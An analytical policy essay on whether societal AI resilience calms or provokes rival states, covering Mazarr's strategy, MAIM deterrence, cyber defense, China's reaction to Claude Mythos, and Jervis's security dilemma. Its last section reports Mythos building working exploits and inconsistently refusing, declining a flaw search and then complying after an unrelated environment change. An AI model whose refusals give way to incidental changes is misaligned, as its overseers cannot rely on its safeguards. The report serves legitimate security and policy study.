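Mazarr first proposes restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. They could work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the United States could avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt at dominance. Mazarr admits that promises would not settle much by themselves, because the two governments trust each other too little.

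The part about shared dangers has some theoretical support. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. Adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse, to the model could create conditions for the players to cooperate.

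The strategy's next element is intelligence. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programs in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and for AI systems escaping control, and become able to identify attackers. This could calm planners, who tend to assume the worst about what they can't see. But intelligence doesn't always calm them, as the American response to the Tallinn system showed.

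Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind. That would spare Washington the kind of fear that leads to desperate acts, but it would also make China harder to reassure, because Beijing cannot easily tell whether heavy American spending is meant to avoid losing or to win.

Mazarr's central proposal is resilience across the whole society, including protection for critical infrastructure, much better cybersecurity, training for the population, disaster recovery, and practice at working with damaged systems. He would also protect the AI industry from attack, and he counts efforts to keep AI systems under human control as part of resilience.

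This argument rests on a forecast about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and arrive in some fields long before others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for greater intelligence to produce proportionate gains. Even where AI helps a great deal, somebody has to validate the discovery or manufacture the product, which can take years. So neither country would suddenly find that the other had an absolute advantage.

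He instead expects a series of separate dangers, such as a criminal group with a new pathogen, an attack on a power grid, or an AI system that causes harm no one intended. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from a great power. Destroying China's data centers would not protect an American city from a pathogen made in a garage, but early detection and good hospitals might.

The political scientist James Fearon reached a compatible conclusion in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argued that AGI would not let any state safely disarm a nuclear rival. An attacker could not test such a strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon was more worried about individuals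 and small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, falling behind in AI would be much less dangerous for a nuclear-armed country than its leaders might fear.

### When a frightened state decides to wait

A hypothetical example shows how resilience could prevent a war. Suppose a state sees a 30 percent chance that its rival's lead in AI will do it serious harm, which it rates at 100 on some scale. A preventive attack would remove the danger but do the state 20 units of harm. Waiting carries an expected harm of 30 (30 percent of 100), so the state attacks.

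Now suppose the rival is unchanged, but the state has spent a decade making itself resilient and would lose only 50 from the same harm. Waiting has an expected loss of 15, which is less than 20, so the state waits.

The result depends on how likely the state thinks the harm is.

| Chance of serious harm | Expected cost of waiting, without resilience | Expected cost of waiting, with resilience | Effect of resilience when an attack costs 20 |
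|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 5 | None: the state waits either way |
| 30 percent | 30 | 15 | The state waits instead of attacking |
| 60 percent | 60 | 30 | None: the state attacks either way |

With these numbers, resilience changes the decision only when the state puts the chance of harm between 20 and 40 percent. Below 20 percent it would not attack anyway, and above 40 percent it would still attack unless it had more resilience. If it could cut the harm from 100 to less than 20, it would never attack, even if it were certain that the harm was coming.

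The United States and China may be in the top row. Mazarr wrote that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, noted that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. A government with that plan would rather steal American research than destroy it. In that case, resilience would be insurance in case leaders became more frightened, but it would explain little of the present calm.

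In this example, the resilient state is the one that might attack. American resilience makes China safer, because a less frightened United States is less likely to attack Chinese data centers. It does not directly reduce China's fear of an American lead, which would take Chinese resilience. In the usual Cold War reasoning about shelters, by contrast, each superpower had reason to dislike the other's shelters. If Mazarr is right, the United States should want Chinese hospitals and power companies to patch their software, and might even help them.

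Resilience can also protect the target. Suppose the rival has spread out and hardened its AI industry so well that a preventive attack has only an even chance of working. The attacker loses 20 by attacking and still faces half of the original danger of 30, for a total expected loss of 35. Waiting has an expected loss of 30, so even a state with no resilience of its own would wait.

The cost of 20 is the least certain number in the example. Mueller pointed out that a high chance of failure does little to deter an attack that costs the attacker little, and some ways of sabotaging an AI program would cost very little. If quiet sabotage costs only 2, a state facing an expected loss of 15 will try it, whether or not its rival is resilient. The cost is higher if the state expects its victim to identify it and retaliate, which is a good reason for Mazarr to include the ability to trace attacks in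 his strategy.

It is also hard to cut a loss in half. Mueller warned that a defense with some gaps may be worth little, because the attacker can choose the weak points. His warning applies best to a deliberate attack by a capable state. Accidents aren't aimed at the weakest hospital, and most criminals don't look for it, so a country that has protected half its hospitals may well have avoided a good part of the harm from both.

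### Resilience in place of guaranteed retaliation

Mazarr thinks resilience can deter AI-driven attacks as guaranteed retaliation deterred nuclear ones. He attributes the nuclear peace to each superpower's secure second strike. In the same way, a country that can keep functioning through an AI-driven attack can retaliate, and an attacker who knows this has little to gain.

Suppose a state's AI has found a way to shut down a rival's power grid and telephone network. If the shutdown would paralyze the rival's government and armed forces for a month, the attack might look like a chance to win. But if the rival's commanders have their own generators and engineers can restore the grid in two days, the attack would only enrage an enemy that can still fight.

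The comparison works well for generators at command posts, which help preserve the ability to retaliate, as buried silos did. It works less well for hospitals, which in Schelling's terms protect people rather than weapons. Mazarr could fairly say that a government is easier to blackmail when its citizens lack heat or medical care, but a hospital with patched software still contributes less to retaliation than a working command post.

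Guaranteed retaliation also kept the peace because it would hurt the attacker. In the example, the loss of 20 from attacking must include the damage from the rival's retaliation, which resilience might also reduce. Suppose all 20 comes from retaliation by cyberattack, and resilience halves it. Attacking now means a loss of 10 and waiting means a loss of 15, so the state attacks after all. With these numbers, resilience prevents the attack only if less than half of the original loss of 20 comes from retaliation that resilience can reduce.

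This is the provocation worry again, but it is probably a smaller problem for AI resilience than it was for missile defense. The United States and China could answer a serious attack with missiles, including nuclear ones, and spare power-grid transformers give little protection against those. The worry is more realistic in a long exchange of cyberattacks that both sides want to keep short of open war. The better-protected country could then hit harder with less fear of the reply.

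In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller also modeled their strategy on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. (In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack is to absorb it before retaliating.) They said that an all-out race is dangerous when each side expects the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is meant to deter wars over AI without slowing American progress, partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They wanted the United States to put avoiding disaster first and keep its leaders' options open for as long as possible, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

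In another part of the Rideout strategy, which Mazarr emphasizes less, the United States would develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. Frelinger and Mueller expect this to promote stability by discouraging aggression. It might, since a rival is less tempted to use a new weapon against a country that can counter it. But a way to counter a rival's weapon is much more like a missile interceptor than a software patch for a hospital. Their claim that the whole strategy is stabilizing therefore needs more support for this part than for the resilience part.

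### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Another argument for resilience is that dangerous AI is hard to keep out of the wrong hands. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026. They noted that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because researchers everywhere know the basic techniques, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

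If controls can gain only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan reasoned, governments should use those months to prepare. They pointed to computer security, where programmers have long had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download many of these tools for free, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, in part because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. For a while, though, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that AI might upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

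Their approach to biological attacks is similar. Someone who learns from an AI system how to make a pathogen still has to buy materials, use specialized equipment and acquire practical skill. Governments can make each step harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and that helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about misuse rather than war between great powers, but their argument matters for both. A government that relies on nonproliferation for its safety has to worry about every laboratory in its rival's country, because any of them might build or release the model it fears. It may feel compelled to spy on those laboratories, cut off their chips or threaten them. A government that can cope with a dangerous model has less reason to do any of this.

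They also argued that nonproliferation can fail all at once. If a country relies mainly on it, a single discovery that makes models much cheaper to train "could be enough to cause instability", and the damage will be worse because nobody has prepared. This argument is quite persuasive. Resilience fails one part at a time, so if one hospital misses a software patch or one laboratory misses an outbreak, the others go on working.

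Resilience can calm rivals only once it exists, and building it requires Congress, federal agencies, local governments and private companies to act together for years. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the American government was bad at such coordination, and suspected that restrictions on AI companies tempt officials partly because a president can impose them alone. Their answer was for the government to get better at ordinary policymaking. That may be right, but leaders who fear a rival this year will not be reassured by a program that Congress might fund in the next decade.

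*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), by Ramzanali and Sitaraman, puts resilience at the center of policy for a broader reason. As Society Speaks' *Naar een grootschalige strategie voor AI-veerkracht* (2026) summarizes it, growing use of AI is likely to change society in significant and possibly threatening ways, and a strategy built around resilience is the best response. That reasoning would justify the spending even if resilience had no effect on rivals, so a government could begin without first settling whether resilience calms them.

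### If AI advances suddenly

Mazarr says his argument could change if "a single, profound threshold" appeared on the road to superintelligence and forced a country to confront strategic defeat. In the example, this would move a state from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. Its estimate of the chance of serious harm would rise from 30 to 60 percent within a month, and the resilience that had kept it waiting would no longer be enough.

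A sudden advance would also leave no time to prepare. A utility that ordered large transformers after the breakthrough would not have them within a few weeks. Mazarr's strategy therefore works best if, as he expects, each new danger gives governments some warning of the next.

He calls the gradual, uneven path an "objective reality" that leaders will be able to see. That path is better treated as a forecast, since well-informed people disagree about it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that governments and armies would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

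Resilience would help with some sudden advances and not others. Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind a breakthrough that makes dangerous AI cheap, so that thousands of people can get it. Strong defenses are valuable in that case because nobody can find and stop everyone who has the technology. Mazarr's exception is a breakthrough that gives one country a decisive advantage over another. Defenses such as better-protected hospitals would do little to reassure a government that was about to lose.

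Mueller argued that the actual speed of AI progress matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is a month from dominance will reason the same way as one that is right. He advised the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admitted that the American government has little influence over what is said about AGI. AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims, because such claims attract investors.

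### Less provocative than sabotage

Mazarr describes his strategy as "less provocative" than MAIM. This seems right, but a strategy can be much less provocative than a threat of sabotage and still provoke a rival. Comparing his strategy with doing nothing, or with only its resilience part, would be more informative.

Resilience alone would probably alarm very few people. Mueller judged that many resilience measures "pose little or no threat to others" and found them especially attractive for that reason. The burden, in money or lost efficiency, falls mainly on those who adopt them. Mazarr's other elements are more likely to cause alarm. China might well see expanded American intelligence-gathering as spying and continued American investment as racing.

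Even harmless measures could matter to a competitor if they worked very well. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compared the AI competition to a marathon and scored each country by its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the winner of the initial sprint gains 12 a year from AI and loses 7 of it to accidents, while a slower but better-prepared country gains 10 and loses 3. After ten years, the sprinter has a net gain of 50 and the slower country has 70. This should calm a country that fears coming second in the sprint, because that need not be a disaster.

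But Jackson also argued that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones. A rival that took this seriously might resent a resilient country for the same reason it would resent one with better factories. It could respond without threatening anyone, by making its own hospitals and power companies more resilient. Two countries that raced in this way would both end up safer, as Brennan hoped they would with missile defense.

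A harder problem arises when a country wants to reassure its rivals that they could punish it if it misbehaved. As Mueller put it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Governments hardly face this choice with most AI resilience, because few rivals would feel safer knowing that American hospitals were easy to hack. They would face it with defenses that could stop a rival's most important means of retaliation, and some of the Rideout strategy's measures against AI-enabled weapons might eventually do that.

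## The view that some AI defenses would still alarm a rival

Mazarr counts protection for the AI industry as part of resilience and expects it to calm rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect heavy protection to alarm rivals. They think a country that armored its data centers against a rival could provoke the attack it was preparing for.

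### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from what a government would fear if its rival came close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a more demanding definition than Mazarr's. A rival that kept control of such a system might invent weapons that nobody could match, and if it lost control, the system could endanger everybody. The government is in danger either way, so it has a strong reason to stop the project before finding out which will happen.

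The rival probably also has the means to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) pointed out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They also noted that most AI laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could begin by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the buildings. Each government knows that its rivals can do this, so none expects to complete a bid for dominance without interference.

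Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which a country retaliates after an attack, MAIM has a country sabotage a rival's project as soon as it looks dangerous enough, before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the threat therefore works even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it. Their clearest example of a dangerous project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. They hope MAIM can hold off such projects for some years, until governments can check on one another more reliably.

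Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any of this would deter a determined state. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea as an example of hype about military AI. But if MAIM describes how rivals would behave, it has clear implications for defenses.

### An ABM Treaty for data centers

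The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept each superpower's cities open to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a precedent for leaving AI projects open to sabotage, and they propose "formal understandings" against fortifying them. If a country buried its data centers beyond a rival's reach, the rival would lose its way of stopping that country's bid for dominance.

A hypothetical example shows why a government might act before its rival's bunkers were finished. Suppose the government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will try for dominance next year, which would do the government 100 units of harm. It can sabotage the rival's project at any time, at a loss to itself of 5 units, and it is confident of seeing the attempt early enough to stop it. If it waits, it will probably never need to act, and its expected loss is half a unit (10 percent of 5).

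Now the rival starts moving its data centers underground, and by next year sabotage will no longer work. Waiting carries an expected loss of 10, while sabotage today still carries a loss of 5. The government had been content to watch but now has a reason to strike, even though it thinks its rival is no more likely than before to try for dominance. Slow construction is especially dangerous here because it gives the government time to strike before the work is finished. The slow construction of the large radars covered by the 1972 treaty, by contrast, was reassuring.

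The example also shows where Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree. Mazarr's argument works best for data centers that are already well protected, because a rival gains little by attacking what it can't destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about the years of construction and about what the owner might do once the protection is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggested that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting other countries' projects or stealing their best models.

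Hendrycks and Khoja also objected that fortification reveals intent. If a country hardened its AI projects while ignoring demands for transparency and negotiation, its rivals would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This argument is less convincing. Under MAIM, every country with an advanced AI project faces a threat of sabotage, so even a country that only wanted to keep its laboratories running would have good reason to protect them. They could answer that an innocent country would accept inspections. Perhaps it would, but inspectors learn where the buildings are and how they work, and a saboteur needs the same information.

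### What MAIM leaves free to protect

Hendrycks and colleagues object to security strong enough to keep out a superpower, which they say would raise the risk of escalation. They accept protections for hospitals, power grids and ordinary software, and they recommend making infrastructure tougher and stocking protective equipment, much as Mazarr does. They also want AI companies to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals.

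Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can borrow from the ABM Treaty and still favor resilience because the hostages under MAIM are AI projects rather than people, as they were for Schelling. Patching every hospital's software and duplicating every transformer in Chicago would leave the data centers as easy to sabotage as before. A shield over a data center physically resembles one over a missile silo, but it protects the project the rival fears rather than a means of retaliation.

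The line is harder to draw inside an AI company. Passwords, guards and staff checks that keep out a criminal gang also hinder a foreign intelligence service. A company that improves its security every year to stop thieves might end up with something close to what Hendrycks and his co-authors warn against. A rival that relied on spying to judge how dangerous the company's work was would know less each year, and might assume the worst.

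A missile shield would also alarm rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues list one as a possible "defensive superweapon" that a country might build with the help of superintelligence. If it worked, it would stop nuclear retaliation, so McNamara's argument would apply almost unchanged. But a missile defense designed with AI's help is not a form of AI resilience.

### Losing a cheap way in

A worry about software defenses covers much more of ordinary resilience. In *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, Rohlf (2024) asked what would happen if AI greatly improved computer security. Defenders have long been at a disadvantage because defense costs much more than attack. Rohlf thought AI could help defenders more than attackers and raise the cost of an attack by orders of magnitude.

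This would help a hospital but make things harder for governments that depend on hacking. Rohlf noted that small states with few resources routinely break into American organizations, which lets them compete with a much larger power. Suppose one of them spends $10 million a year and gets into 100 foreign networks. If AI makes each break-in ten times as expensive, the same budget buys only ten. Rohlf feared that such states would see the new defenses as a threat, or would worry about "losing their low cost means of access", and that this could lead to an arms race or escalation beyond cyberattacks.

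How alarming the loss would be depends on what the access was for. A government that was reading its rival's emails would lose information, which is annoying and may make it more suspicious. But if it had hidden malicious software in the rival's power grid for use in a war, it might feel pressure in a crisis to use that software before the next round of patches removed it, much as a country with exposed missiles feels pressure to launch them. Rohlf did not make this last claim, but his argument leads to it.

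He was cautious about how likely this was. AI might create more software flaws than it fixed, and good defenses don't protect organizations that don't install them. He compared the change to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which made traditional surveillance harder without ending it. Skilled government hackers would probably adapt, while common criminals would find many targets not worth the effort.

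### The reaction to Mythos

In 2024 Rohlf was describing a possibility. On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* recounts that the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organizations for defensive work, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase.

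ChinaTalk found that Chinese technology writers were at first more impressed than hostile, though one outlet imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies whose values it approved of. By June the complaints were sharper. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported a speech in Beijing in which Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou thought the United States had been astute to give more than 40 organizations access, and he said China's exclusion put it at a strategic disadvantage. He wanted a Chinese equivalent that would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like the one nuclear-armed states have against one another.

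In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, made a similar complaint. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks to China's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

These reactions support only part of Rohlf's argument. Zhou complained that Americans could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems for flaws while China had no access to the model. Chen also wrote about attacks on Chinese systems. Neither seems to have minded that American banks were becoming harder to hack. So the alarm was not about the patches but about being left out, and about a tool that can attack as well as defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also raises this risk in using AI for resilience. The lack of complaints about the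 patches is only weak evidence that they cause no alarm, because a Chinese intelligence chief would be unlikely to complain in public about losing the ability to hack American networks. Zhou also sells security products, so warning of a national emergency may bring him business.

Rohlf thought it plausible that whichever state dominated computing hardware and expertise would gain a nearly permanent lead. Such a lead now looks less likely in hacking models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, reports that a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI promised a Chinese model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. It also gives a forecast of February 2027 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that a Chinese security firm already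 claims to find flaws with AI on a scale approaching that of Mythos, though a company's own claim needs checking.

If the forecasts are right, the United States will have had this advantage for less than a year. China could then run its own version of Project Glasswing, and both countries would have safer banks and more capable hackers. Whether they felt safer would depend on whether they paid more attention to the banks or the hackers.

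### The shielded aggressor

Hendrycks and his co-authors object to armor for AI projects, and Rohlf worries about cyber defenses. Nobody seems to have argued at length that resilience across a whole society would provoke rivals as missile defense did. Anyone making that case would have to draw on their arguments and on the older idea that a well-protected state may become a bully. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests in two sentences that a country with better bunkers might want to start more wars, and that its enemies might attack because of the bunkers.

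Suppose a state wants to force its rival to give up a disputed island by using AI to disrupt the rival's ports and banks. Success would be worth 30 units to the state, but the rival would retaliate with its own AI-driven attacks, doing 40 units of damage to the state. The state would lose 10 units overall, so it leaves the island alone.

Over the next decade the state patches its software, stocks spare grid equipment and trains its hospitals to work without computers. The same retaliation would now cause it a loss of only 10. Coercion would bring a net gain of 20, so the state is tempted to try it. None of these defenses can hurt anyone, but the threat of retaliation no longer protects its rival.

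The outcome changes if the rival becomes resilient too. In the table, resilience removes three quarters of the harm from an AI-driven attack. The gain from coercion is proportional to the harm the state can threaten, so that gain shrinks as well.

| Who is resilient | Gain from coercion | Cost of retaliation | Net result for the coercing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 40 | Loses 10, so it refrains |
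| Only the coercing state | 30 | 10 | Gains 20, so it is tempted |
| Only the rival | 7.5 | 40 | Loses 32.5, so it refrains |
| Both | 7.5 | 10 | Loses 2.5, so it refrains |

Resilience is dangerous when only one side has it, as Wigner thought was true of evacuation. A rival that fell behind could catch up by patching its own hospitals and banks, or it could build stronger cyberweapons. If it chose weapons and only a quarter of the harm got through, it would need attacks more than three times as damaging as before to bring the harm from retaliation back above 30. Defensive measures such as stocking spare transformers would then have set off the kind of arms race McNamara predicted.

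The argument holds only if resilience works very well against a capable state. Here, resilience tempts the coercing state only if it removes more than a quarter of the harm from retaliation. Even that may be hard to achieve, because Mueller's warning about gaps applies to a rival's hackers. The argument also holds only if the rival has no better way to retaliate. But resilience would not affect the rival's missiles, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that even artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

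Even so, a cautious planner might act without proof of a threat, as McNamara's staff did in response to the defenses around Moscow. American writing about resilience could feed such suspicions. One RAND paper describes resilience as a way to build national advantage and uses civil defense as a model. Its advice is sensible and mostly concerns accidents and disruption, but a Chinese official looking for signs of ambition could take the word "advantage" as one.

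### A precedent off the Chinese coast

China's non-nuclear defenses have alarmed the United States in this way. China has spent decades acquiring weapons that make it dangerous for foreign ships and aircraft to approach its coast, a capability military planners call anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD. The Diplomat's *AirSea Battle, A2/AD and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2013) allowed that China quite likely saw these weapons as protection against American attack. Washington feared that China wanted to keep American forces away so that it could attack weaker neighbors such as Taiwan and the Philippines.

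In this case, the threat is to a third country. The United States may not fear a Chinese invasion of its own territory, but it has promised to help some of China's neighbors, and it can't do that if its ships can't get close. AI resilience could raise the same fear. Suppose American planners expected to slow an invasion of Taiwan by disrupting Chinese railways and ports with cyberattacks. If China hardened those systems, the United States would have one less way to help Taiwan, even if China had only wanted to stop criminals.

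But the comparison makes AI resilience look more threatening than it is. A missile that sinks an approaching warship can also sink a ship bringing supplies to Taiwan. A railway could already carry troops before its software was hardened, so the new software would matter to an invasion only if the United States had been counting on breaking the old software.

### When protection frees somebody else to attack

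The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* comes closest to a general argument against defensive technology. The essayist objects to the idea that countries can become safe from AI and engineered pathogens mainly by speeding up defensive inventions, and cites missile defense as one that can be very destabilizing. The essay is the first in a series and leaves detailed discussion of AI for later installments, so its examples come from an imaginary war.

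It divides the cost of attacking by the cost of defending, once for each country as the attacker. Countryland would pay three times as much to attack its rival Nationplace as Nationplace would pay to defend itself, a ratio of 3. Nationplace could attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would pay to defend itself, a ratio of one sixth. The product of the two ratios is one half, and any product below 1 means that both countries do better by attacking. If Countryland builds walls that raise Nationplace's ratio from one sixth to 1, the product rises to 3 and both do better by not attacking, so up to this point the walls have made peace more likely.

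A third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It has never used the weapon against Countryland because the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's walls now keep the sick in as well as invaders out, so Stateground can release the disease with much less fear of infecting itself. The essayist admits that the walls might not stop enough travelers to have this effect, and suggests that Countryland could avoid the problem by allying with Stateground.

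In this story Countryland's walls embolden its enemy, whereas the shielded aggressor's defenses embolden the aggressor itself. In both cases, fear of the consequences had been holding an attacker back. With computers, an attacker's fear that the harm will spread to itself is realistic. In 2017 Russian military hackers released destructive software in Ukraine, later called NotPetya, which spread around the world and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. A country whose own companies could withstand such software would have one less reason not to release it.

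This result implies that patching can be harmful, but it applies only to a state already willing to release something so hard to control. Most attackers have other reasons to hold back, such as the risk of discovery and retaliation. The benefit to ordinary companies is also much more certain than the added temptation to attack, since NotPetya damaged companies that had no quarrel with Russia and would have benefited from better defenses.

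## Whether civilian ownership makes a defense harmless to a rival

The US Army ran Nike-X, while hospitals, power companies, software firms and health agencies run most AI resilience efforts. People who doubt the Cold War analogy often begin with this difference. A hospital's IT department has neither orders nor weapons to attack anyone, so a rival's planner should be able to ignore it.

Civilian ownership does offer a rival some reassurance, because a government that wanted to turn thousands of hospitals and utilities to military use would have to tell a great many people, and some of them would talk. But none of the six steps in the argument against missile defense involves who owns the interceptors. President Kennedy moved American civil defense from a civilian agency into the Defense Department in 1961, and President Carter moved it out again in 1979, to the new Federal Emergency Management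 Agency. Neither move would have changed a Soviet planner's estimate of how many Americans would survive retaliation.

### Jervis's two variables

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states can live with each other's weapons in some periods and not in others. He argued that the answer depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe.

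In a crisis, ease of attack rewards striking first. In peacetime, it affects how much each side must spend to offset the other's purchases. Suppose country A adds 100 units of forces and country B needs only 50 to restore its safety. A then needs 25 to respond, B needs 12.5, and so on, so the two together never add more than 200. If each side instead needs 150 units to offset 100, the responses grow from 150 to 225 to 338 and keep growing until one side runs out of money.

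Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defense looks like offense | Most dangerous: even peaceful states may do best to attack | Some mutual fear, but peaceful states can usually all be fairly safe |
| Defense looks different from offense | Peaceful states need not alarm each other, but aggression is possible | Safest |

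He thought Europe before the First World War resembled the most dangerous case.

His rough test of a defensive weapon is whether it can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. A fort passes because it can't move. He noted that a householder who puts bars on her windows alarms only criminals. The bars don't threaten her neighbors because they can't be used to break into a house. Civilian ownership isn't enough to make a tool harmless, since a burglar with a crowbar is also a civilian and does alarm the neighbors.

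The test has exceptions. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops. Germany built forts on its western border in the 1930s, and its foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would change their policies once they saw that France could no longer come to their aid. In the nuclear case Jervis, much like Schelling, counted the hardening of missile silos as purely defensive and the defense of cities, including shelters, as mostly offensive. This classification reverses common sense, and it holds only where peace depends on each side's ability to punish the other.

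Jervis did not include ownership among his variables. Civilian ownership could still be a useful clue to those variables if civilians only ever ran plainly defensive systems.

### Four measures

The table applies Jervis's test to four common kinds of AI resilience.

| Measure | Who builds or runs it | Could it serve an attack? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched hospital software | Software firms write corrections and hospitals install them | Hardly, though a correction can reveal the flaw to people attacking unpatched systems | Partly: most corrections are public, but it is harder to see who has installed them |
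| Vaccine stocks and pathogen monitoring | Drug companies, laboratories and health agencies | Vaccines could protect an attacker's own people, and some laboratories handle dangerous microbes | Stocks, fairly easily; laboratory work, only with inspections |
| Spare grid equipment | Manufacturers and utilities | No | Yes |
| AI models that find software flaws | AI companies, security firms and government research agencies | Yes | Hardly at all |

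Spare transformers are an easy case because no arrangement of them would threaten a rival. In the disarmament talks between the world wars, a committee of military experts held that weapons that could move only after long delay were fit only for defending a state's own territory. Large transformers are also slow to move, since each weighs a few hundred tons and needs a special rail car. A foreign government could count the spares in a utility's yard.

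Patched software is nearly as harmless, but once a company publishes a patch, a skilled attacker can compare the old program with the new one, work out the flaw and use it on anyone who has not yet installed the patch. If this takes criminals 30 days, a hospital that installs patches after 20 days is safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to two days, the same hospital is exposed for 18 days. A patch written for American hospitals could therefore leave a slower Chinese hospital worse off for a while. The Chinese hospital can remedy this by installing the patch sooner, which threatens nobody.

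Vaccines are more ambiguous in theory. A state that planned to release smallpox would first want enough vaccine for its own population. The United States has held about that much since the 2000s and has said so publicly, yet the stockpile has caused little visible alarm. Smallpox vaccine was an obvious precaution after the 2001 anthrax letters, and stockpiling it does nothing to spread the disease.

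Biology also shows that a defense can be harmless to a rival and still inadequate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubted that governments could make advanced AI safe by investing in defensive inventions, because biological weapons "appear much easier to weaponize than to defend against". If Barnett and Scher are right, vaccine stocks and sewage monitoring belong in the category where peaceful states need not alarm each other but aggression is possible. Such measures give a rival little to fear, partly because they offer such imperfect protection.

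### How a model proves that a flaw is real

AI models that find software flaws fit Jervis's test badly. Cloudflare, a private company that protects websites, received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing*, its engineers ran the model on more than 50 of the company's own code repositories. The model differed from earlier ones mainly in what it did after it noticed a problem. It combined several small flaws, each of little use alone, into a working attack. It also wrote code to trigger a suspected flaw, ran the code in an isolated test environment and, if nothing happened, revised its theory and tried again.

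Other advanced models found many of the same flaws but usually stopped before showing that anyone could exploit them. Cloudflare's engineers valued that proof because automated searches produce many false alarms, and someone has to check each one. A working demonstration let them go straight to the repair. An attacker wants the same demonstration, so all the defensive work the model does before the repair is also preparation for an attack.

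The version Cloudflare used lacked the extra safeguards that AI companies put on models they sell to the public. It refused some requests on its own, but not consistently. Once, it declined to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, though the code was the same. Cloudflare concluded that any model this capable would need more safeguards before a general release.

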